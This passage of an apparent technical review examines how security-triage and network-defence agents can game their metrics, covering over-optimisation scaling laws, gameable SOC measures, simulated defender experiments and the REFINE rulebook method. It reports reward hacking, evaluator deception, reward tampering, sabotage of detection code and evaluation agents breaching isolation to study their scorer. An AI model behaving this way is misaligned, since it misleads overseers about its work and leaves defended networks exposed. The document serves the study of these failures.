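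The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. One of their two methods, best-of-*n*, draws *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. For this method, the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number *α* sets the early benefit, and *β* sets how quickly exploitation of the proxy's errors reduces it. According to the formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and all the benefit is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

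Training the reward model on more data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models did not over-optimise more than smaller ones.

If ordinary bell-curve noise were the only problem, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different shape or other forms of Goodhart's law also contributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the shape of the noise determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal or harmful to it. Harm becomes more likely when the gap between measure and goal has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not negligible. Enforcement scores probably have such gaps, because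 one careless suppression rule can close thousands of alerts at once.

The rise and fall also appears without a reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model straight from preference data, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. An operator who trains an agent directly on analysts' preferences therefore shouldn't expect to avoid the problem.

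The newest addition concerns how much data a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the permitted KL divergence from the original model. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Collecting more data helps, but very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M* and raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a large reward model, and it explained between 97% and 99% of the variation.

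The proof by Aouad and colleagues assumes that whoever selects the pairs for comparison has no information about which answers are better. An incident log breaks that assumption when the enforcement agent sends analysts the alerts that look most dangerous. Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, but that noise was random, unlike the errors in a log that counts every unreviewed closure as harmless. An operator therefore can't use the formula to work out how much retraining a particular log will support.

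If an operator retrains an agent repeatedly and limits only how far each version may move from the previous one, many small updates can still take the agent a long way from the last version that anybody tested properly.

### Official advice on security metrics

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has advised on how to measure a security operations centre, though with human analysts in mind. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, criticises several popular measures in a blog post. According to Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* (2026), he argues that judging analysts by how quickly they close tickets pushes them to dismiss alerts as false positives instead of investigating. Counting detection rules encourages people to write many poor ones. Measuring log volume can give a false sense of coverage and may reduce how long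 the team can keep useful data.

Chismon would judge a security operations centre by whether it detects and responds to attacks in time. Real intrusions should be rare, so he recommends testing with simulated ones. Testers can attack covertly (red teaming) or work openly with the defenders (purple teaming). Purple teaming loses some realism but leaves time to test more kinds of attack.

Managers may still want to use ticket counts to track the health of the service from week to week. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, Chismon would let them keep such figures but not report them outside the team, and arguably not to the analysts either. The equivalent for a learning agent would be to keep a figure out of its training reward, but the figure would still shape the agent if managers used it to decide which version to deploy.

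This is expert advice, without measurements of how often bad metrics lead to missed attacks. Security vendors give similar warnings. Google Cloud writes that security operations centres become faster but less effective when they fixate on the time taken to address an alert. Vendors have products to sell, but their agreement is at least consistent with the theory.

### Six measures and how to inflate them

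Each of the usual measures of an enforcement agent can easily be raised without improving security. For each one, a second measure would show when this has happened, though some of these take considerable effort to collect.

| Measure | What raises it without more security | What exposes this |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Dismissing nearly every alert | Share of planted attacks caught |
| Alerts closed | Hasty dismissals, or rules that generate easy false alarms | Random audit of closed alerts, repeat incidents |
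| Time to respond | Giving up on attacks that take long to find | Share of simulated attacks stopped by a deadline |
| Number of blocks | Blocking harmless or near-identical targets | Random audit of blocks, attacks that continue afterwards |
| Confirmed precision | Escalating only the most obvious threats | Planted attacks, labels from analysts who haven't seen the agent's verdict |
| Incidents recorded | Splitting one attack into many entries, or not looking | Incidents reported by outsiders, count of separate attacks |

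Counting closed alerts is a little safer with people than with software. Palo Alto Networks' *Do Your SOC Metrics Incentivize Bad Behavior?* describes 8 to 13 events per analyst per hour as reasonable, and a figure such as 100 as a sign that analysts are overwhelmed and rushing. An agent can handle thousands of alerts an hour, so a high count is no longer a warning sign. Repeat incidents are a better warning sign, because a threat that keeps coming back either wasn't investigated properly or was investigated without the findings being used to strengthen the defences.

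Average response time can fall because an agent misses more attacks, a flaw that affects even the measures the NCSC prefers. Suppose the agent in the running example stops 15 of its 18 detected threats in 10 minutes each, and the other three, which are harder to recognise, in five hours each. Its average is about 58 minutes. If a retrained version stops detecting the three hard ones, the average falls to 10 minutes, because an attack that nobody detects has no detection time and drops out of the calculation. Simulated attacks solve this because testers know how many they launched and can count the undetected ones as failures.

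The number of blocks depends heavily on whether the agent blocks individual addresses or a broader pattern. If an attacker uses one tool from 500 addresses, the agent can record 500 blocks by blocking each address, or one by blocking the tool's characteristic traffic, which would probably work better. Blocks are also harder to audit than closures because their outcomes stay unknown.

Confirmed precision is the share of escalations that analysts confirm. The agent in the running example could raise it from 15% to 100% by escalating only the five most obvious threats each day, but it would then miss the other 15 threats. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found a milder version of this conflict, in which the fraud detector with the more precise alerts was worse at ranking payments overall.

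The number of recorded incidents can mislead in either direction, depending on how managers read it. If they treat a high number as proof of productivity, the agent can log one stolen account that triggered a dozen alerts as a dozen incidents. If they treat a low number as proof of safety, the agent can merge separate attacks or dismiss them.

*An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)*, from the research firm Forrester, calls a metric on its own useless and recommends reading metrics in pairs, such as detection accuracy and the average time to detect an attack. Pairs help only if the two metrics don't miss the same errors. For example, recall looks perfect when it is calculated from the agent's log alone, so an agent that escalated only five obvious threats would score 100% on both precision and recall. At least one metric in the pair has to come from a source that the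 agent's decisions can't affect, such as planted attacks or outside reports.

### Three routes to a better score

An agent's score can rise because it handles events differently, because different entries reach the log, or because the people who label the entries judge them differently. These routes differ in how much skill they require and which checks can detect them.

Most of the tricks in the table only change how the agent handles events, just as the boat circled instead of racing. Selection alone can produce them. Suppose an operator trains ten versions that differ only in how suspicious an alert must be before they escalate it, and keeps the most accurate. If real threats are as hard to pick out as in the running example, the operator will tend to keep the version that escalates almost nothing, and no version needs to represent the score internally. Best-of-*n* in Gao and colleagues'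 experiments selected answers in the same way. The language model didn't learn or plan anything about the reward model, but picking the top-rated answer from enough attempts eventually lowered the gold score.

What enters the log can also change without anyone planning it. The security company Rapid7 (2022) describes an operations centre where human analysts had to approve every new detection rule. They mainly wanted to triage alerts quickly, so they tended to accept rules whose alerts they could easily mark as false positives, and to reject rules whose alerts were more often real threats but took longer to investigate. Rapid7 doesn't think the analysts were doing anything wrong by their own standards. The centre ended up with a huge number of false alarms that analysts could easily dismiss, and dismissing them counted as success.

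An enforcement agent with permission to tune detection rules could drift the same way. If the agent scores better when rules produce fewer alerts, retraining will favour versions that silence rules, including rules that occasionally catch an attack. A random audit of closed alerts works on the first route but fails here, because the missed attacks never triggered an alert. Planted attacks can reveal the silenced rules, provided that testers launch them on the network instead of inserting finished alerts into the agent's queue.

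A system can go further and change the score itself, which is called reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a very advanced AI that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. This would ordinarily require planning, because the system would have to work out where the score is stored, gain access and alter it. The early steps bring no reward by themselves, so trial and error is unlikely to produce the whole sequence. But the difficulty depends on the agent's permissions. If an agent can edit dispositions as part of its normal work, changing "missed attack" to "duplicate" takes one step, and selection could easily produce that behavior.

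Third, a score can rise because the people who label are fooled. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a simulated robot hand was trained from human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made the evaluator think it was grasping. This didn't require a model of human vision, because attempts that looked right on camera presumably earned approval, and training reinforced them.

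The same process can affect a triage agent that writes reasons for its verdicts. Bono's phishing trial gives a rough idea of the possible effect. If analysts reviewed 100 malicious emails that an agent had wrongly closed, then at the trial's error rates they would find 83 of the mistakes working unaided, but only 54 if they saw the agent's verdict and a plausible reason. The apparent number of missed attacks would fall by about a third with no change in the agent's decisions. If the operator then rewarded explanations that reviewers accepted, retraining would favour persuasive explanations, whether or not they were correct. The trial's analysts showed no clear deference to mistaken alarms, so this process probably hides missed attacks more than false alarms.

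An agent that plans well could send doubtful cases to the most lenient analyst or hold them until the end of a shift. If the agent already controls who receives a case and when, selection during training could produce the same habits without planning. Planning matters most for loopholes that random variation in training would almost never uncover, because a more capable agent can search for them deliberately.

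### Recent evidence from frontier models

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less reassuring, though none of it comes from a test of an enforcement agent.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, studied a model during reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's real training. The researchers first gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks, and chose tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a test program exit early in a way that counted as a pass. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as trying to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was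 acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

The researchers set up the conditions for cheating, so the study is poor evidence of how often reward hacking arises unprompted. It is relevant to security operations because the cheating spread to other behaviours. An enforcement agent that learned to close alerts improperly might likewise become less trustworthy in work that nobody was scoring. Whether this would happen is unknown, because programming tests and security alerts are quite different.

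Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the estimates robust. Similarly, if an operator compares two versions of an enforcement agent and one closes an alert by suppressing the rule behind it, the operator must decide whether to count that as a closed alert, a failure or an invalid test. That decision could change which version looks better.

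In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in an evaluation of their hacking abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August investigation of the attack, METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

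That behaviour goes well beyond choosing among thresholds, because the agents sought out information about the scorer over many steps. Their task was to attack systems, so breaking into one was closer to their assigned work than it would be for an agent that triages alerts. But an enforcement agent could game its score more easily, because it often has permission to read the log used to calculate its score, and sometimes to write to it, while the evaluation agents had to break into another company's systems to learn about their scorer.

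## What experiments with simulated network defenders show

In a simulated network, researchers always know which machines the attacker controls, so they can check whether a defence agent with a better score has actually kept the attacker out. A security team can't check this from its incident log alone. The experiments below train agents from scratch against scripted attackers to test how the choice of reward affects them. None of the experiments retrains an agent on a real log.

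### How a simulated defender learns

Many researchers use a simulation called CAGE 2, the second challenge in a public competition named the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the challenge and its results. The network belongs to an imaginary factory and has 13 machines: five user computers, three enterprise servers that support them, the defender's own machine, three operational computers, and the operational server that keeps the factory running. The attacker starts with full control of one user computer, which the defender can't win back, and tries to reach the operational server and disrupt it.

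At each step the agent receives 52 bits of information, four for each machine. Two of the four show whether the attacker seems to have scanned or exploited the machine, and the other two show how much access the attacker seems to have (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*). The agent then picks one of 145 actions, most of which combine a type of action with a target machine. It can analyse a machine, remove an intruder who has only ordinary user access, or set up a decoy service to waste the attacker's time. It can also restore a machine to a clean state, which removes even an intruder with full control but interrupts whatever the machine was doing. Reinforcement learning trains the agent over many simulated attacks.

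The standard CAGE 2 reward consists entirely of penalties:

$$R = -0.1\,h - s - a - 10\,i$$

The variable *h* is the number of user or operational computers the attacker fully controls, excluding the one it started with, and *s* is the number of servers it fully controls. The value of *a* is 1 if the agent restores a machine in that step, and *i* is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. A perfect defence scores zero. If the attacker controls two user computers besides its first and one server while the agent restores a machine, the reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2.

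This is a dense reward, meaning that it gives the agent feedback in a wide range of situations. Dense rewards usually speed up learning, but they also require designers to score very different outcomes on the same scale. In CAGE 2, restoring a machine carries the same penalty as leaving the attacker in control of a server for one step, or of a user computer for ten. Such numbers can be quite arbitrary. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, used a language model to write rewards for a more proactive defender in another simulator. Placing a decoy scored −20 points in the human experts' version, +20 in one of the proactive versions and −5 in the other.

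### Five rewards in two simulators

A sparse reward is zero except in the few situations that matter most. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared three sparse rewards with two dense ones. They used MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with its bugs fixed, and Yawning Titan, a much more abstract simulator.

| Reward | Points per step in Yawning Titan | Points per step in MiniCAGE |
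|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still among the user computers |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
| Complex dense | −1 for each compromised machine, plus charges for actions | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

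In Yawning Titan, the researchers connected between 2 and 50 machines in a line. The attacker entered at a fixed machine and attacked in 90% of steps, and every attack succeeded. The researchers trained 25 agents for each reward in each setting, then tested every agent in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The main results come from agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Bates and colleagues also changed how they scored the finished agents. Simulators usually calculate the reward at the end of a step, after both sides have acted. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if no attack had happened. On a real network, the attacker might have copied files in the meantime. They therefore counted compromised machines in the middle of each step as well as at the end, and used the higher count as their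 ground-truth score, so a lower score is better. When the attacker moves first, the best possible average is 0.9, because the attacker compromises a machine in 90% of steps whatever the defender does.

| Reward | Average machines compromised, all settings | Average with 50 machines, attacker first | Optimal agents out of 25, same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 0.90 | 25 |
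| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 0.90 | 25 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 10.05 | 0 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 12.53 | 0 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 22.84 | 0 |

The agents in this table could place decoys. Without decoys, the dense rewards did slightly better in the 50-machine setting. Dense negative produced two optimal agents and complex dense produced four, while the two leading sparse rewards still produced 25 each.

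The sparse negative reward did worst because it penalises an agent only when every machine is compromised, so an agent that loses 49 of 50 machines receives no penalty. The penalty also becomes rarer as the defence improves, which gives a competent agent less and less to learn from.

### Poor learning rather than gaming

In Yawning Titan, agents trained on dense rewards scored poorly even on those rewards, so these results are not reward hacking. With the attacker moving first, agents trained on the sparse positive reward ended every step with a clean network. That behaviour would also have earned zero, the maximum, under the dense negative reward, yet agents trained on the dense negative reward averaged about −493 points per episode across the network sizes. The complex dense reward deducts half a point for each restore, so restoring a machine at every step would have lost 50 points an episode,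 but agents trained on that reward lost 658.

The dense-reward agents therefore did badly on their own reward as well as on the ground truth. Training failed to find behaviour that would have scored highly on that reward. This is evidence that some rewards are harder to learn from than others, even when they roughly match the intended goal.

The winning behaviour would also be disruptive on a real network. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on the sparse positive reward restored a machine in all 100 steps, compared with 81 for agents trained on the complex dense reward. Nobody could work on a machine that the agent kept resetting. The simulation had no users who could report this disruption, and the ground-truth score counts only compromised machines. Bates and colleagues write that sparse rewards can lead agents to use disruptive actions sparingly without explicit instruction.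 This happened in MiniCAGE but not in this setting.

### Where the standard reward did better

In MiniCAGE the advantage of sparse rewards was small, and on some measures it disappeared:

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard CAGE 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average machines compromised | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Average in the worst 5% of cases | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
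| Full takeovers of enterprise servers per episode | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Restores per episode | 66 | 75 | 86 |

The 95% confidence intervals for 1.29 and 1.41 overlap slightly. Which agent is better depends on how important each machine is, because the ground-truth score counts a user's computer and the factory's most important server equally. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward mostly kept the attacker among the user computers, but they allowed about nine times as many disruptions of the operational server as agents trained on the standard reward. The standard agents repeatedly lost enterprise servers and fought the attacker there. Bates and colleagues suggest that keeping the attacker stuck close to the operational server might be the best way to protect it if nothing else matters. They call this untenable in practice, although a factory whose production stops with that server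 might accept losing enterprise servers to protect it.

The relative sizes of the penalties in the standard reward may explain the difference. That reward penalizes restoring a user computer as much as leaving it compromised for ten steps, and the agents trained on it made only 16 of their 86 restores on user computers. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward, which has no penalty for restoring, made 63 of their 66 restores there. This is the study's best evidence that a badly chosen penalty can steer a defender's behavior, but it compares whole reward functions and doesn't isolate the effect of that one penalty.

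When Bates and colleagues scored all the agents with the standard reward, those trained on it averaged −0.99 points per step, compared with −1.01 for sparse positive-negative and −1.37 for sparse positive. Both sparse rewards produced better median scores than the standard reward. The researchers attribute the lower averages to disruptions of the operational server, but their own counts don't fit that explanation. The sparse positive agents caused 0.28 disruptions per episode, which at ten points each lowered their score by less than 0.03 points per step. The sparse positive-negative agents caused far more disruptions and still had a better average.

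Agents trained with the sparse negative reward allowed the most disruptions of the operational server, 4.93 per episode, even though that reward penalised nothing else. An operator who rewards an enforcement agent only for avoiding a disastrous breach could have the same problem, because breaches are too rare for the agent to learn which earlier decisions mattered.

*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, found another exception. The dense negative reward beat the sparse positive one in Yawning Titan networks of ten or more machines if the defender moved first and had no decoys. With 50 machines, an average of 8.30 were compromised under the dense reward and 12.68 under the sparse one. In that setting, a step ends with a clean network only if the attacker happens to do nothing, so the agent rarely receives the sparse reward. When the agents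 could place decoys, the sparse positive reward did much better than the dense negative one, with an average of 1.36 compromised machines against 8.42.

Agents trained on any of the five rewards performed poorly when the order of moves was random, which is the most realistic setting according to the 2026 study. In the 50-machine network, agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward had an average of 18 machines compromised, compared with 27 to 33 for the other four rewards. The best single agent kept the average to 0.94, so a good defence was possible, but training seldom produced one. An agent that looks optimal when attacker and defender take turns may be far from optimal when they don't.

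### Defences that fit the simulator

Agents can also do well by learning the peculiarities of a simulation. CAGE 2 has two active, scripted attackers. One knows the network and heads straight for the operational server, while the other explores each section before moving on. Foley and colleagues trained a specialist defender for each attacker, along with a controller to choose between them. One version of the controller identified the attacker as the explorer if it scanned two different machines within the first four steps. The researchers found this rule by studying the scripts and deliberately designed the system to use the difference between them. A real intruder could defeat the rule by scanning in a different order. Kiely and colleagues report that designs with a controller and specialists generally did best in the competition.

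Bugs may have raised scores too. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, note that the winning CAGE 2 agent got its best scores on the simulator as it was before the organisers patched it, a month after the deadline. Before the patch, one exploit failed on two of the user computers, and the agent's first observation wrongly showed that the attacker had scanned every machine. The researchers retrained the winner on the patched version before using it as a baseline.

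*CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports more bugs in the same simulator. Only some types of exploit reliably affected the defender's reward, and the agent's observations sometimes failed to show that the attacker had taken over a machine. Training gives an agent little incentive to prevent attacks that never reduce its reward. Emerson and colleagues think the bugs probably influenced the strategies that agents learned. Both papers show that agents could have exploited bugs, but neither traces a particular learned behaviour to a particular bug.

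The evidence of wasteful habits is better. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, examined the agents that came first and third in CAGE 2. The standard reward doesn't penalize removing an intruder, and about 56% of the winner's actions were removals. Well under 1% of those removals targeted a machine where they could work, so a team that judged this agent by its number of interventions would have overestimated its usefulness.

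Both agents also overused restores, which carry a score penalty. For about 65–70% of their restores, removal would have worked just as well without a penalty. This overuse lowered the agents' own scores, so they weren't gaming the reward. It may have been a precaution, since roughly one successful exploit in four or five gave the attacker full control immediately, and removal fails against an intruder with full control.

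### Simulated users and the price of disruption

Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained without simulated users may learn to protect a network in ways that significantly disrupt normal traffic. They recommend simulating users whose behaviour is varied enough to produce harmless anomalies, and basing that behaviour on real logs where possible. They were writing up the results of an online workshop in November 2025, where 25 experts from universities, industry and government discussed how to build better simulators.

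CAGE 2 only partly meets this standard. Its underlying software includes a simulated user who sets off false alarms, as Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) describe in *Beyond CAGE*. But restoring a machine carries the same one-point penalty whether it interrupts nobody or the whole factory. Claypoole and colleagues argue that the penalty should depend on the number and type of users affected. CAGE 4, a later challenge, penalises the defence when it stops simulated users from doing their work.

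Adding more realistic actions makes it harder to set the right penalties. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) let CAGE 2 defenders disconnect machines from the network, with a penalty of 0.2 points for a user computer, 0.4 for an enterprise server and 0.5 for an operational machine. Disconnecting the operational server also makes any attempt to disrupt it fail, which saves the defender ten points. An agent could therefore gain by taking the factory's most important server offline. Tholl and colleagues judged their agents by reward and don't report whether any did this.

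The workshop's other advice covers ways a simulated score can mislead. Hicks and colleagues warn against "magic" observations, such as a field that tells the agent whether a machine is compromised, because no real monitoring tool could supply it reliably. They suggest using varied attackers that adapt and reporting results from several independent training runs. They also want researchers to measure what happens to the network, such as which machines the attacker reaches, instead of relying on the average reward. They favour sparse rewards too, but Hicks and Bates helped write both the workshop paper and the experiments it cites on this point, so the advice does not independently confirm those results.

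### From the simulator to the incident log

Tholl and colleagues write that nobody uses agents trained in these simulators to defend working networks. Hicks and colleagues mention a UK defence programme that had some success moving an agent from a simulator to a real system, though it took a lot of engineering. Experiments with simulated defenders are therefore indirect evidence even about other network-defence agents, and more indirect still about a language model that triages alerts.

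Some of the lessons probably apply anyway. Scoring an agent only at the end of each step is much like using a dashboard that counts infected machines at midnight. An agent that let an attacker in every morning and repaired the damage every afternoon would have a perfect record. Turn order also matters, because an agent trained on sequences in which a response follows each alert may do badly when an attacker acts twice before it can respond.

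The advice to use sparse rewards is harder to transfer to agents retrained on their own logs. Bates and colleagues say their positive reward works if the agent's designers can tell when the network is free of compromise, and that it helps that each episode starts in or near that state. An incident log isn't enough to establish that a network is clean, so an agent rewarded for each day without a recorded compromise could earn the reward by dismissing every alert. The reward that did best in Yawning Titan could be one of the easiest to game if an operator calculated it from the agent's own log.

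## Language-model agents that rewrite their own rules from past cases

The simulated defenders learned by changing their weights. A language-model agent can instead learn through changes to the written rules or stored memory that it reads with each alert. Another language model can read past alerts and their dispositions, look for cases where the current text led to a wrong verdict, and rewrite that text. The agent applies the new text to the next alerts, and those verdicts can become input to the next rewrite.

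Most experiments with such agents use tasks like customer service, coding or online shopping. The only security results in this section come from REFINE's alert-triage tests and from one of the three agents in a study of memory by Xiong and colleagues.

### How REFINE writes a rulebook

*REFINE* is the work of researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu and East China Normal University. They used four types of alert from a large company's security operations centre:

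- phishing emails
- suspicious programs running on a computer, called host-process alerts
- attempts to steal NTLM hashes, the scrambled passwords that Windows uses for logins
- signs that an infected machine is contacting an attacker's server, called command-and-control alerts

For each type, the system learned from 100 past alerts, and the researchers tested it on 150 later alerts. The labels were the analysts' everyday decisions to dismiss or escalate each alert.

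A language model first reads all 100 alerts and drafts a rulebook with core principles, a triage procedure, lessons from past cases and edge cases. The system then improves the draft gradually. It picks a rulebook and five alerts, prioritizing threats the rulebook missed and then false alarms. The agent judges the five alerts, and a language model reads its reasoning and revises the rulebook, up to three times. Each revision must catch at least as many of the batch's threats as the best version so far and improve either recall or accuracy. If one of these revisions catches every threat in the batch, the system tests it on all 100 alerts and may add it to a pool of promising rulebooks.

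At the end, a gate rejects every rulebook in the pool that missed a threat among the 100 alerts. The most accurate of the remaining rulebooks goes into use. If none remains, the alerts go to human analysts.

In one run on the NTLM alerts, the first draft of the rulebook caught all eight threats but also escalated 44 of the 92 harmless alerts. A revision that had the agent trust local software meeting four conditions raised accuracy from 56% to 86%, but the agent then missed two threats. Two further revisions were each correct on all five of their own alerts but on only 21% and 22% of the full hundred. The search later produced a rulebook with 94% accuracy that missed one threat. The gate rejected it in favor of one with 91% accuracy that missed none but raised four more false alarms.

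Without the gate, the search would have ranked the rulebook with the missed threat higher. The search's score rises by three points for closing a harmless alert and one for escalating a threat. It falls by one point for a missed threat, and false alarms don't affect it. Missing one more threat therefore lowers the score by two points, while closing one more harmless alert raises it by three.

### Results on later alerts

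The researchers compared REFINE with two general-purpose methods for improving an agent's instructions. GEPA evolves a pool of candidate prompts, using a language model to analyse their mistakes. ACE keeps adding rules to a growing playbook. Both optimised accuracy in this comparison, so they could accept more missed threats in exchange for fewer false alarms. All three methods used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the same budget of 1,000 single-alert judgments per alert type. The comparison also included an agent with no rulebook.

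The table gives recall on the later alerts, with accuracy in brackets. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Later alerts (threats / harmless) | No rulebook | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (66 / 84) | 0.977 (0.490) | 0.847 (0.727) | 0.843 (0.717) | 1.000 (0.630) |
| Host process (60 / 90) | 0.773 (0.720) | 0.490 (0.730) | 0.580 (0.753) | 0.807 (0.777) |
| NTLM hash (19 / 131) | 0.827 (0.547) | 0.490 (0.873) | 0.917 (0.817) | 1.000 (0.537) |
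| Command and control (5 / 145) | 1.000 (0.887) | 0.933 (0.987) | 1.000 (0.990) | 1.000 (0.983) |

GEPA had lower recall than the agent with no rulebook on all four types of alert, and ACE had lower recall on two. On host-process alerts, the agent without a rulebook missed about 14 of the 60 threats. After learning from past cases, ACE's agent missed about 25 and GEPA's about 31. This is unusually direct evidence that learning from a real security log can make an agent worse at catching threats, even with analysts' labels.

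This did not show in ACE's scores during learning. Its recall on the host-process learning set was 0.992, or one miss across three runs of 40 threats each, but fell to 0.580 on later alerts. REFINE's recall also fell, from 1.000 to 0.807. The latter was the best result for this type of alert, but REFINE caught only about two more threats than were caught with no rulebook.

Of the 150 NTLM alerts, 131 were harmless, so an agent that dismissed every alert would have an accuracy of 0.873. GEPA had the same accuracy and caught only about half of the threats. REFINE caught all 19 threats, but its accuracy was 0.537 because it closed only about 47% of the harmless alerts, slightly fewer than the agent with no rulebook.

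REFINE had closed about 90% of the harmless NTLM alerts in its learning set. The later alerts came mostly from the same detection rule, but 87.7% of the harmless ones involved programs absent from the learning set, such as new security tools and applications that employees had begun to use. REFINE dismissed 87.5% of the harmless alerts about familiar programs and 47.4% of those about unfamiliar ones. This is ordinary concept drift, and it led to extra work for analysts instead of missed attacks. On phishing alerts, REFINE had perfect recall but also passed about two-thirds of the harmless cases to analysts, so it saved them relatively little reading.

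The gate alone doesn't explain REFINE's advantage over ACE. When the researchers applied the same gate to ACE's playbooks, none of the three phishing runs contained one that passed. Two of the three runs on host-process alerts did, and the chosen playbooks had an average recall of 0.575 on later alerts. When the researchers removed other parts of REFINE, such as the first draft based on all 100 alerts, no run on the host-process alerts produced a rulebook that passed the gate.

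The comparison is still somewhat unfair to GEPA and ACE, because an operator could have set them to optimise a score that counts one missed threat as heavily as many false alarms. *REFINE* argues that such a score would fail because one edit to a rulebook can make recall drop directly from 1.0 to 0.75. But the learning set has only eight threats, so recall can only move in steps of 0.125, and some of the abruptness comes from the small sample. *REFINE* reports no test of a weighted score.

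Repeating the learning stage with another model, Kimi-K2.6, again produced perfect recall on all four learning sets. The paper doesn't report how those rulebooks performed on later alerts, where the host-process result had been weakest.

### What a perfect learning score proves

A rulebook that misses none of eight threats may still miss many others. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses among *n* independent threats is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

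$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Alert type | Threats in learning set, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate | Missed on later alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 50 | 6% | 0 of 66 |
| Host process | 40 | 7% | about 12 of 60 (19%) |
| Command and control | 9 | 28% | 0 of 5 |
| NTLM hash | 8 | 31% | 0 of 19 |

A rulebook would have to catch about 300 threats without a miss to bring the limit down to 1%. The running example has 20 real threats a day across all alert types, so an operator might wait months to collect 300 of one type.

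Even these limits are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the threats weren't used to write the rulebook. REFINE wrote its rulebooks from the same alerts it used to check them, and it checked many candidates. A rulebook that misses 20% of all threats has a 17% chance of catching all eight in the learning set. If the system tries ten such rulebooks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes the gate is 84%. Real candidates descend from one another, so their results aren't independent, but the search still favours rulebooks that happen to catch these eight threats.

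The host-process alerts confirm the problem, with a later miss rate of 19% against a limit of 7%. Drift may explain some of the difference, since the later alerts came from a different period, but the experiment can't separate drift from overfitting.

The later alerts are a fairer test because REFINE never learned from them. For them, the formula gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 4% for phishing, 15% for NTLM and 45% for command and control. Perfect recall is therefore reasonably good evidence that REFINE misses few phishing threats, but almost no evidence that it does so for command and control, where the test contained only five threats.

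### Whose standard the rulebook learns

A "threat" in these experiments is an alert that an analyst escalated, so perfect recall means that the agent escalated every alert that the analysts did. If the analysts had dismissed a real attack, a rulebook that dismissed it too would have scored as more accurate. This is a realistic possibility, because some analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study dismissed real threats.

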